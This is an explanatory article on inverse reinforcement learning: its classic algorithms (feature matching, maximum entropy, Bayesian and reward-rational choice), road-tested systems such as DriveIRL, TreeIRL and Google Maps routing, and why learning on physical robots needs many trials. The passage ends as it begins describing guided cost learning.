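# Inverse reinforcement learning from human signals on physical robots and language-instructed agents

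## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what does it take from people?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a person's goals from their behaviour. It starts from a record of someone doing a task, correcting or comparing attempts at it, or describing it. From this it produces a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a numerical score for how good it is for the task. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), which starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

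Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that control engineers had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control. Much of its appeal for robotics is that people can often show a task that they could not specify in numbers.

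### A mug and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full mug across a desk with an open laptop in the way. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the *state* as a minimal set of variables that, together with future commands, determines how the system will evolve. Here, that means the arm's joint angles and speeds, the mug's position and tilt, and the laptop's position. An *action* is one command to the motors. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from picking the mug up to putting it down.

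The reward function scores each step of the trajectory, and the sum of those scores is the *return* (many methods give later steps slightly less weight). A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and the arm needs one with a high expected return.

Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a "laptop task" in which a robot must hold a cup upright and avoid moving it over electronics. The reward depends on about 95 yes-or-no features of the state, including distances to objects, the gripper's orientation, and whether an object is electronic.

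### Why not write the reward down, or copy the motion?

A programmer could try to write the mug reward by hand, with 10 points for arriving, minus 1 for each second and minus some amount for every moment above the keyboard. The keyboard penalty is hard to set. If it is too small, the best policy cuts across the laptop to save two seconds, but if it is too large, an arm whose movements are slightly unpredictable may do best by never picking up the mug.

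Highway driving poses the same difficulty with more terms to weigh. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, choice of lane and the nuisance of changing lanes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights. Engineers tend to adjust such weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. An optimiser can also exploit a badly chosen reward in ways its designer never intended, according to Gammelli's textbook.

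*Behaviour cloning* learns without a reward. A person guides the arm by hand or by remote control to carry the mug a few dozen times, and a standard supervised-learning method fits a function from states to actions. This can work well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes ALVINN, a 1980s Carnegie Mellon project that drove a vehicle across North America using a network with a single hidden layer of five units to turn input images into steering commands.

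But a cloned policy is only as good as its mapping from states to actions. If the laptop was on the left in every recording, the policy may well swing the mug straight over the laptop when it is on the right. Small errors also compound, because each one takes the arm a little further from the states in the recordings.

The person follows an arc to keep coffee off electronics, and that reason stays the same wherever the laptop is. IRL tries to recover the reason, and a planner then uses it to find a new arc when the laptop moves. Osa and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot whose developers learned a cost for footsteps from expert demonstrations. Because they learned the cost rather than the steps themselves, the footstep planner could apply the same strategy to different terrain.

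Learning a reward can also let the robot outperform its teacher. Someone with an unsteady hand still shows, over several attempts, that the mug should stay upright, and a planner that maximises the inferred reward may hold it steadier than the person did. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

Both advantages depend on getting the reward right, and cloning is the better choice for some tasks. Osa and colleagues base the choice on which description of the behaviour is most compact. Often this is the mapping from states to actions, but the goal may be more compact when the behaviour involves planning far ahead.

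### Guess, solve, compare, adjust

IRL methods differ a good deal in their mathematics, but the classic ones follow the same steps. They start with a guess at the reward, find the behaviour it favours, compare that behaviour with the person's, adjust the guess, and repeat.

Abbeel and Ng gave the loop an early and very clean form. They describe each state s by a list of k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, such as "above the laptop" or "mug upright", and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s). For any policy π they then define its *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that the policy runs up on average:

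μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ]

Here γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count less. The expected return of a policy is then simply w·μ(π). It follows that a policy with the same feature expectations as the expert earns the same return as the expert, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm looks for such a policy:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations, and start a list of policies with an arbitrary one.
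2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use RL to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a bounded number of rounds, and that some policy on the list (or a random mixture of them) then scores within ε of the expert under the expert's unknown reward. The proof assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. The guarantee covers only performance, so the learned weights may differ from the expert's.

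Their best-known test used a simulated highway. One of the two drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and after 30 rounds of the loop they picked a policy by inspection. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for the "nice" style, which avoided collisions, and +0.23 for the "nasty" style, which hit as many cars as possible. Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced each style, but there was no true reward to score them against.

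Step 4 takes the most computation because it requires solving a complete RL problem in every round. Some later methods update the reward and the policy together. One example is adversarial IRL, which trains the reward to distinguish demonstrations from the learner's own attempts.

### The maximum-entropy version

Matching features leaves the answer loose, since many rewards fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere fits anything) and many mixtures of policies match the same features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a principled way to choose. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated features, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no further preference between trajectories. Where actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form.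 Write f(ζ) for the feature totals along a trajectory ζ, and θ for the reward weights:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible trajectories, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal return are equally likely, and each extra point of return multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. This applies the *Boltzmann model* of human choice, in which people usually pick better options, sometimes worse ones, and rarely terrible ones, to whole trajectories.

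Learning then means finding the weights that make the m demonstrations ζ₁ … ζₘ as probable as possible, by maximising the average log-probability

L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ log P(ζᵢ | θ)

and the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ)

where f̃ is the average feature total in the demonstrations and the sum runs over all trajectories. In words: what the person did, minus what the current reward predicts. If people keep further from the laptop than the model expects, the weight on distance goes up.

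For example, suppose the arm can go straight across the laptop, past its edge, or the long way round, and the only feature is "clearance", which is 0, 1 and 2 for these paths. A person takes the long way twice and the edge once, so the demonstrated average is 1.67. At θ = 0, all the paths are equally likely, so the predicted average is 1 and the gradient is +0.67. The predicted average rises to 1.58 at θ = 1 and 1.85 at θ = 2, where the gradient is negative because the prediction is too high. The two averages match at about θ = 1.24. If the person had always taken the long way, the demonstrated average would be 2, which no finite weight can match, and θ would grow without limit unless the method penalised large weights.

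A real task has far too many trajectories to list. Ziebart and colleagues instead sweep through the states twice. A backward pass computes how likely each action is, and a forward pass computes how often each state comes up. Both passes need a model of how actions change the state. A road map provides that model, but a robot arm touching real objects has no equivalent. The 2008 method also relies on an approximation when actions have random outcomes. Maximum causal entropy IRL refines the method to handle that case, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

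For the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh as demonstrations, collecting more than 100,000 miles of driving over twelve weeks. From these they learned weights for 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. When the model was given the start and end of a trip it had not seen, its most likely route matched the driver's for 78.8% of the distance on average. The fastest route matched for 72.4%, and the best competing learning method for 77.7%. The gain over the competing method is modest, though statistically significant. The test compared predictions with recorded trips, and no vehicle drove using the learned reward.

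### Pushes, off switches and words as choices

Demonstrations take effort, and people reveal what they want in plenty of other ways. Someone may grab the arm and push it away from the laptop, or hit the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers most of these signals. Treat whatever the person did as a choice c from a set of options C, and translate each option into a robot trajectory with a "grounding function" ψ. The Boltzmann model then gives

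P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the return under a candidate reward and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost never errs. Maximum-entropy IRL is the case in which the options are all possible trajectories, the grounding changes nothing, and the size of θ absorbs β.

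| Signal | Options in the model | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory shown |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The preferred trajectory |
| Correction by pushing the arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Off: the motion so far, then standing still. Nothing: the full planned motion |
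| Instruction in words | Every instruction that would make sense here | Any trajectory that satisfies the words, all equally likely |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person had expected |
| State of the room | Every state the room could be in | The human activity that would have led to that state |

The last row relies on an everyday inference. An unworn carpet beside a worn path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet, so a robot that arrives later should probably avoid it too.

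Counting the options helps most with the instruction row. "Keep the mug away from the laptop" is literally consistent with never moving the mug, but a person who wanted that would have said "leave it there". The formula compares the chosen words with the alternatives, so it gives that reading less weight.

If each signal depends only on the reward, a method can also combine signals of different types by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each type. In the simulated environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations gave the most information early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later.

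### One detour, in numbers

Go back to the three paths and suppose that the arm's software considers just two rewards. Under "shortest path" the returns are 2 for straight across, 1 for past the edge and 0 for the long way round. Under "avoid the laptop" they are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts the following:

| Path | If the person wants the shortest path | If the person wants to avoid the laptop |
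|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Past the edge | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Long way round | 0.09 | 0.67 |

Before any demonstration, give each reward a probability of 50%. The person then takes the long way round. Bayes' rule weighs the two rewards by how well each predicted that choice:

P(avoid the laptop | long way round) = (0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.09) ≈ 0.88

One demonstration raised the probability of "avoid the laptop" from 50% to about 88%, and a second identical one would raise it to about 98%. A trip past the edge would not have changed the probability, because it is equally likely under both rewards.

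This is a small example of Bayesian IRL. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the approach in 2007, combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess. Their version, which Bajgar and colleagues also use, applies the Boltzmann model to each action rather than to whole trajectories, which can change how likely each route is. In an example from Ziebart's paper, three equally good routes each get a probability of one third under the trajectory model, while the action model gives one of them a half and the others a quarter each, only because of where the roads fork.

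The 88% also depends on two assumptions about the person, one of which is the value of β. If the true value is 0.25, meaning people choose less reliably than the software assumes, the same detour justifies only 62%. If it is 3, the detour justifies more than 99%.

The other assumption is about which options the person had. Suppose a chair was blocking the straight path, so the person was choosing only between the edge and the long way round. The evidence then supports 73%, but software that still counts the straight path as an option will compute 88%. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the human, a robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. So besides people's behaviour, IRL needs somebody to supply an account of what else they could have done and how carefully they chose.

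### Robots and software agents that take instructions

Some robots now take their tasks in ordinary language. Given the instruction "bring me the mug", a robot has to turn the words and its camera images into motion. Many current systems do this with a *vision-language-action model*, a single network that takes in images and text and outputs actions. The instruction gives the goal but doesn't specify how fast to move, how far to tilt the mug, or whether to keep it away from a laptop. A reward inferred from people's demonstrations or their pushes on the robot could supply those details.

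The other is the software agent, a program that operates websites, files or other programs on a user's behalf. Here the state is what is on the screen or the disk, an action is a click, a keystroke or a command, and a trajectory is the log of a session. The request "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday" is incomplete in the same way as the request for the mug, since it doesn't specify how many hours the user would wait in an airport to save 40 euros. A user who cancels the agent's booking and picks a more expensive direct flight has made what the table of signals lists as a comparison.

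## Where has it worked outside simulation?

Researchers have used rewards learned from people to drive cars through Las Vegas traffic, fly a model helicopter through flips and choose routes in Google Maps. Most published IRL experiments still take place in simulators, which is a common complaint about the method. Whether these three cases answer that complaint depends on what "real-world" means, and researchers use the term in at least four ways.

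In a *recorded-data test*, researchers score a learned reward on existing trajectories, as Ziebart and colleagues did in their Pittsburgh taxi study. In *on-robot execution*, a robot acts on a reward learned beforehand. In *on-robot learning*, the robot's own trials supply the data, and both the reward and the policy change during them. In *use by ordinary people*, the system serves people who are not test staff and who have their own errands to do.

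A system can succeed in one sense without succeeding in another. A learned reward may predict recorded trips well and still produce bad driving, because the recordings don't include what happens after the machine makes a mistake that no human driver made. A system can also help millions of people without controlling a machine.

### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

Driving has the most detailed record. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues at Motional, a company that develops self-driving taxis, presented DriveIRL. By their account, no planner that learned through IRL had driven a real car in busy city traffic before. A planner is the software that decides where the car should be over the next several seconds. Other software detects the surrounding traffic, locates the car on a detailed map, and turns the chosen path into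 steering and braking.

DriveIRL plans in three steps, and only the last involves learning.

1. A generator proposes paths. It takes a range of constant accelerations, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and applies each one along the lane ahead, with smooth curves back to the lane centre if the car has drifted. This usually gives 50 to 150 candidates.
2. A safety filter removes dangerous ones. For each candidate it works out what would happen if the car followed the path for one second and then braked firmly, while every other vehicle braked hard. If the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever drop below 1.5 metres, the candidate goes.
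3. A scorer ranks the rest, and the car follows the path with the highest score until the next round of planning.

The scorer is a small neural network with about 88,700 parameters. Its inputs describe the time to a possible collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the speed limit, sideways acceleration, how well the path continues the last second of motion, and *jerk*, the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel as a jolt.

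Phan-Minh and colleagues trained this network with the maximum-entropy formula, but summed only over the generator's candidates. There are 150 of them, so a computer can calculate the sum directly, and training doesn't require solving an RL problem.

The human's exact path is rarely among the candidates, so the method uses the closest candidate, after discarding any that would have hit somebody. When Phan-Minh and colleagues trained on the exact human path instead, the comfort score in their replay tests fell from 0.84 to 0.55. When they left the unsafe candidates in, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

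The data came from skilled drivers in Las Vegas and consisted of 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, or about 556 hours. Three fifths of the scenes were used for training. The team removed scenes with lane changes because it wanted the system to learn to keep its lane while adjusting speed and distance. The scenes come from nuPlan, a public dataset with 1,282 hours of driving from four cities, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024). People drove all of those hours manually. Many driving datasets include automated driving, and a planner trained on them may learn the automation's flaws.

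Before testing DriveIRL on the road, Phan-Minh and colleagues ran it in a simulated car in replays of 3,000 held-out scenes. The replays used real recordings but were still simulations, because the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and did not react. DriveIRL was compared with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. DriveIRL's average deviation from the human's path (in metres, plus a penalty for pointing the wrong way) was 2.35 without the safety filter and 2.20 with it, against 4.48 for the formula. Collision rates were 0.003 without the filter, 0.001 with it and 0.005 for the formula. The formula scored better on comfort, at 0.90 against 0.83 and 0.82 for the two versions of DriveIRL, although the way the replay moved the car could exaggerate jerk.

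The car then drove on the Strip with a trained operator at the wheel. Without the filter, it drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where the test rules required it. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it. The total of under 16 autonomous miles is enough to show that the system runs on a real car in heavy traffic, but far too little to show how often it fails.

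### TreeIRL and a longer road test

DriveIRL did much worse in a larger test three years later, reported in *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025). This team was also at Motional, and several of its members had worked on DriveIRL. They drove DriveIRL without its filter for 64.3 miles, and the safety driver had to take over for safety reasons about 45 times, or once every 1.43 miles. They write that the earlier planner had inherited some of the safety problems of imitation learning and had needed "multiple takeovers by the safety driver".

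They blamed the generator. Its fixed set of accelerations suits few situations well, so most candidate paths brake too much or too little. Once the filter removes the dangerous ones, there may be no good path left.

TreeIRL keeps the learned scorer but gets its candidates from Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaGo used to play Go. The search plans 8 seconds ahead in half-second steps, choosing one of five levels of jerk at each step. That allows about 150 billion sequences. The software tries only 400, returning more often to branches that have looked good, and passes the 100 most promising to the scorer. It also uses predictions of where other vehicles are going, so it can slow down for a car that is about to cut in.

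TreeIRL's search judges branches with a reward that engineers wrote by hand. The reward's ten terms share six weights, including 10 for collisions, 10 for keeping clear of obstacles, 0.1 for speed and 0.05 for jerk. This reward determines which 100 paths the search produces. TreeIRL then chooses among them with a second, learned reward, which Tomov and colleagues trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving.

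The design also had to be fast, because the planner must run at least ten times a second. The chosen version of the search estimates the outcome of a branch by simulating it forward with the Intelligent Driver Model, and it took about 10 milliseconds on a laptop. Versions that used a learned driving policy for that step took 570 to 910 milliseconds.

The team road-tested four planners on Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars in Las Vegas, with a safety driver and a test engineer on board. Higher numbers are better in every row except the first.

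| | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles driven | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Miles per episode of driving too slowly | none in 115.8 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 134.2 |
| Miles per jerky episode, flagged by the test team | 2.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 13.4 |
| Miles per harsh braking, from logged motion | 8.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 9.6 |
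| Miles per mild uncomfortable braking, from logged motion | 7.2 | 64.3 | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| Miles per tap on the brakes, from logged motion | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The "500+ miles" reported in the paper is the total for all four planners, and TreeIRL drove half of it. Its safety driver took over 15 times, or once every 18 miles. Four of those takeovers prevented traffic-light violations, and none prevented a collision with a vehicle ahead or one cutting in. The takeover rate is much lower than DriveIRL's but still far too high for the car to do without a safety driver.

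Some of the gap between the planners comes from how Tomov and colleagues measured it. Safety drivers take over when the driving feels unsafe, but when the team re-ran the takeovers in simulation, a substantial number would not have ended in a crash. The planners also used different software to control the car. The two DriveIRL versions used *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024), a wrapper that turns a rough planned path into one the car can physically follow, while TreeIRL and the plain tree search used a lighter smoothing step. The team picked whichever worked better for each planner, which is sensible engineering but makes it harder to attribute the gap to the planners themselves.

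Simulation predicted little of how TreeIRL and DriveIRL would compare on the road. In 717 detailed simulations, TreeIRL had 0.03 front collisions per run and DriveIRL had 0.05, and DriveIRL did better on most of the comfort measures. On the road, DriveIRL needed takeovers about twelve times as often as TreeIRL, and the test team flagged its driving as uncomfortable more often. Tomov and colleagues think the takeovers themselves, which involved sudden braking, explain much of the discomfort.

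Both systems handle only part of driving. TreeIRL's search controls speed along the centre of a lane, and lane changes remain future work. DriveIRL learned from scenes without lane changes.

### Routes in Google Maps

Google has applied IRL at a much larger scale, though not to a robot. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward learned from 110 million recorded trips. The road network has about 200 million states, each a road segment, and covers most of the world's roads. The reward gives every segment a score, and the best route is the one with the highest total. Its features include travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit.

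At this size, maximum-entropy IRL has a problem that doesn't show up in small examples. Routes can contain loops, so there are infinitely many of them. Each extra segment lowers a route's weight but also multiplies the number of possible routes. Suppose every junction offers three ways onward and every segment has a reward of −1. The combined weight of all routes of a given length then grows by a factor of 3 × e⁻¹ ≈ 1.10 with each added segment, so the sum Z, which normalizes the probabilities, is infinite. If each segment has a reward of −1.2, the factor is 0.90 and the sum is finite. The Google researchers proved a general condition for the sum to be finite, and in training they saw the problem as sudden jumps in the error whenever rewards came close to zero.

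Receding Horizon Inverse Planning assumes that a driver chooses with some randomness for the next H road segments, then follows the best route. It is the same as maximum-entropy IRL when H is infinite, and the same as the Bayesian version that applies the Boltzmann model to each action when H is 1. A horizon of 10 segments gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. However, the new algorithm improved accuracy by only 0.23 percentage points over the next-best IRL method for driving.

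The main test used recorded data to measure how often the highest-scoring route matched, segment for segment, the one the driver had taken. Google's existing scores, which combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide. The learned reward matched 49.6%, the 15.9% relative improvement that Google reported. For scooters and other two-wheelers, the reported gain was 24.1% across nine metropolitan areas, because two-wheeler data did not exist worldwide.

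The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so Google Maps had already suggested a route to each of them, and presumably many followed it. The model may therefore have learned partly to reproduce the app's earlier suggestions, and matching a recorded trip is not quite the same as matching the route the driver would have preferred.

Google Maps is also the only case that reached ordinary users. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, reported improvements for users but gave no figures. The results came from live A/B experiments, in which some users get the new routes and others the old ones. Deployment was easy by the standards of robotics because Google computes and stores the score of every road segment in advance, and an ordinary route-search algorithm then uses those scores to find a route.

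### Helicopters, rough ground and pedestrians

In earlier work, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) had a pilot fly a radio-controlled helicopter and used the flights to help find a reward and a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. They then computed a controller from both. The helicopter flew a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of funnel, in which it circles with its nose or tail pointing inwards. They reported that no autonomous helicopter had completed any of the four before.

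Four years later, in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) reported a helicopter that flew "chaos", which many consider the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, after the pilot had demonstrated only flips on the spot. Replaying the pilot's stick movements could not have produced this manoeuvre.

It is less clear whether the helicopter work counts as IRL. Osa and colleagues classify the 2010 work as behaviour cloning with a dynamics model. They describe a system that learned a flight path over time from the demonstrations, then used a controller to work out how to follow it. The 2006 work fits the definition of IRL better, since the pilot's flights helped to set the reward. Neither study compared its result with that of a hand-written reward on the same helicopter.

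Off-road driving is a closer fit. In *Learning to Search* (2009), Nathan Ratliff, David Silver and Andrew Bagnell started with a planner that finds the lowest-cost path across a map, and adjusted the cost of each type of terrain until the planner's paths resembled an expert's. Their trials included hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving through natural terrain. Their method, LEARCH, was later used as a baseline in Google's nine metropolitan areas. With a simple weighted sum of road features, it matched 42.4% of car trips, slightly below the 42.7% matched by penalties that engineers had spent years tuning by hand.

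In *Socially compliant mobile robot navigation via inverse reinforcement learning* (2016), Henrik Kretzschmar and colleagues fitted a model to the way pedestrians move around each other, including whether they pass on the left or the right. They tested the model against recorded pedestrian behaviour and used it to steer a mobile robot through an office with people in it.

Sorted by the four meanings, the cases come out as follows.

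| Case | Recorded-data test | A machine acted on the reward | Learned by trial on the machine | Ordinary people used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh taxi routes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google Maps routing | Yes, with a 15.9% relative gain for cars | No, people drove | No | Yes, in live experiments |
| DriveIRL | Replay of recorded scenes | Yes, 16 miles in 2022 and 152 in the 2025 comparison | No | No |
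| TreeIRL | Replay of recorded scenes | Yes, 268 miles | No | No |
| Aerobatic helicopters | Not the main test | Yes | No | No |
| Off-road driving | Not the main test | Yes, hundreds of kilometres | No | No |
| Navigation among pedestrians | Yes | Yes, in an office | No | No |

The column for learning by trial on the machine is empty because none of the systems above depended on it. Guided cost learning and the more recent MPAIL2 do learn this way.

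### What the successes have in common

In all these cases, engineers already had a good way to turn a reward into behaviour. Google had a map of the road network and fast algorithms for finding routes through it. Motional's planners had lane maps and simple equations for how a car speeds up and slows down. The helicopter team fitted a model of the aircraft to flight data, and the off-road vehicle came with a path planner. The inner loop of IRL, which finds the best behaviour for the current guess at the reward, therefore took little computation or was at least feasible.

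The learned reward was also used for a fairly easy task. In Motional's cars it ranked a short list of paths that all followed the lane, so even a poor choice was usually tolerable. On six-second scenes, the best candidate on DriveIRL's list deviated from the human's path by only 0.31, while the one the scorer picked deviated by 1.22. A better scorer could therefore have picked paths closer to the human's from the same list.

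Demonstrations were plentiful in driving and routing because people drive anyway, and being recorded takes no extra effort. Few people can fly helicopter aerobatics, so the helicopter team relied on an expert pilot and a good model of the aircraft.

Something other than the learned reward also kept people safe. DriveIRL had its filter, TreeIRL had hand-written collision penalties, and both had a safety driver. In Google Maps, the driver can ignore a bad turn. Heim and colleagues measured the effect of one such safeguard, a wrapper, on a different planner that had learned by copying human drivers. In simulation, the wrapper cut front collisions from 0.057 to 0.008 per scenario once it took obstacles into account, but the average distance covered also fell from 215 to 136 metres. When DriveIRL used the wrapper on the road, the team left the constraints for other vehicles switched off, so DriveIRL's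 takeover figures reflect its own handling of traffic.

A robot arm in a home kitchen has fewer of these advantages. No equation describes very well what happens when a gripper pushes a half-full bag of rice, people don't record a thousand hours of table-setting in the course of daily life, and even a short list of sensible motions is hard to produce.

### How much credit does the learned reward deserve?

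The cleanest evidence on a moving machine comes from comparing TreeIRL with tree search alone. Both used the same search, cars and smoothing step. The only difference was that TreeIRL used a scorer to choose among 100 paths, while the plain version took the path the search ranked highest.

The planner with the scorer had 15 takeovers in 268 miles, and the one without it had 15 in 116 miles, a rate 2.3 times as high. If takeovers occur independently, a standard calculation puts the true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 5. The scorer probably made the car safer, but with so few takeovers, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

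The scorer is supposed to help most with comfort. The test team flagged jerky driving 4.7 times less often, but the car's logged motion shows a smaller change. Mild uncomfortable braking was 2.2 times rarer, harsh braking only about 8% rarer, and taps on the brakes about 3% rarer. DriveIRL had only one logged episode of mild uncomfortable braking in 64 miles, far fewer than TreeIRL, although Tomov and colleagues write that the road results "overwhelmingly favor TreeIRL across all metrics". People in the car may notice roughness that the logged measures miss. They may also have known which planner was driving, and their expectations could then have affected the flags.

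For Google Maps, the published results allow a finer breakdown. These are the shares of car trips matched exactly in the nine metropolitan areas, with the new algorithm behind all four learned versions:

| What scores each road segment | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% |
| A small neural network on road features | 46.3% |
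| A separate learned adjustment for every segment | 49.3% |
| The neural network and the separate adjustments | 50.3% |

Learning general preferences, such as how much drivers dislike a rough surface, raised the match rate by about 3.5 points. The separate adjustments added another 4. Some of these adjustments correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so the old scores sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model gave that segment a large bonus. This correction helps people driving through Nottingham but doesn't show what drivers prefer elsewhere. Other adjustments probably capture real preferences that the listed features miss, but the published figures don't show how much each kind contributed.

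According to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, all the learned models fine-tuned the existing hand-written penalties. Google's result therefore shows that IRL can improve a good reward, but not that it can discover one.

There is also some doubt about whether the scorers in Motional's cars are rewards in the full sense. They are trained to pick the candidate closest to what a human did, with the same formula that any 100-category classifier would use. The practical promise of a reward is that it should stay useful when the planner or the situation changes. TreeIRL does not test that promise, because the team trained a new scorer for the new generator. One obvious test would be to let a learned reward guide the search itself, which Tomov and colleagues propose as a possible next step. The car would then rely on the learned reward for avoiding collisions as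 well as for comfort.

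## Why does it need so many trials on a robot, and is that changing?

Route planners and self-driving cars can quickly compute the best behaviour for a given reward, but a robot arm that handles real objects usually has to find it through physical attempts unless it has a good simulator. Each time the reward changes, so does the best behaviour, and the arm has to practise again.

In their simulated highway experiment, Abbeel and Ng ran their loop for 30 rounds and solved a complete RL problem in each. If a robot arm needed only 100 attempts to solve each problem, and each attempt took 20 seconds including the time to put the object back, 30 rounds would take 3,000 attempts and nearly 17 hours. This roughly matches practice, where existing IRL methods can need thousands of attempts, according to *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han,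 Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026).

Besides taking time, trials on a real robot need somebody to pick up the mug and reset the desk, which a simulator does with one command. Gears and joints wear, so the arm behaves a little differently at the end of training than at the start. The early trials also carry some danger, because the arm is maximising a guess at the right reward. After two or three updates, that reward may increase with distance from the laptop but not account for the tilt of the mug, and the best policy for it could spill the coffee.

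*Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) traces IRL's need for trials to three causes. The inferred reward keeps changing, which undermines the policy trained on it. Even with a fixed reward, the policy has to explore. Behaviour cloning can give the policy a head start, but the first RL updates tend to erase that advantage.

### Why not practise in a simulator?

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys why a policy tuned in simulation may fail on hardware. It distinguishes the *reality gap*, the differences between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well one policy performs in the two. A simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because a policy that tolerates the differences can still transfer well.

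Contact is a major difficulty in simulating a robot arm. Real materials deform under pressure, friction varies with speed, and two surfaces can stick, slip or separate from one moment to the next. Simulators simplify contact to run fast, so a policy trained in one may grip a real object in a way that lets it slip. Most simulators also treat motors as responding instantly, while real motors lag, have play in their gears, and are controlled through filters that the manufacturer may not disclose. RL can make these errors worse because it searches for whatever behavior scores well, which may be behavior that exploits a flaw in the simulated physics.

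Aljalbout and colleagues also describe mismatches between simulation and reality that come from how engineers set up the learning problem. Simulated rewards often use information that a real robot lacks, such as exact collision data. Simulated resets can place an object at a precise position with a preset speed, so the policy practises in situations it will never meet in reality. Simulated people usually follow predefined motion patterns, which a policy can also exploit.

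Even so, training in simulation has produced four-legged robots that cross rough ground and drones that beat human champions in races. It could also help IRL, but IRL has an extra problem when the reward is computed from images. The demonstrations come from a real camera and the attempts from a renderer, so a reward trained to tell the two apart could learn only to recognise rendered images. Somebody would also have to rebuild each new kitchen or desk in software before the robot could practise there.

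### Guided cost learning

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) avoids solving a full RL problem in every round by updating the reward during policy training, so that both the reward and the policy change a little after each small batch of attempts. The paper uses a *cost*, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so the robot tries to keep it low.

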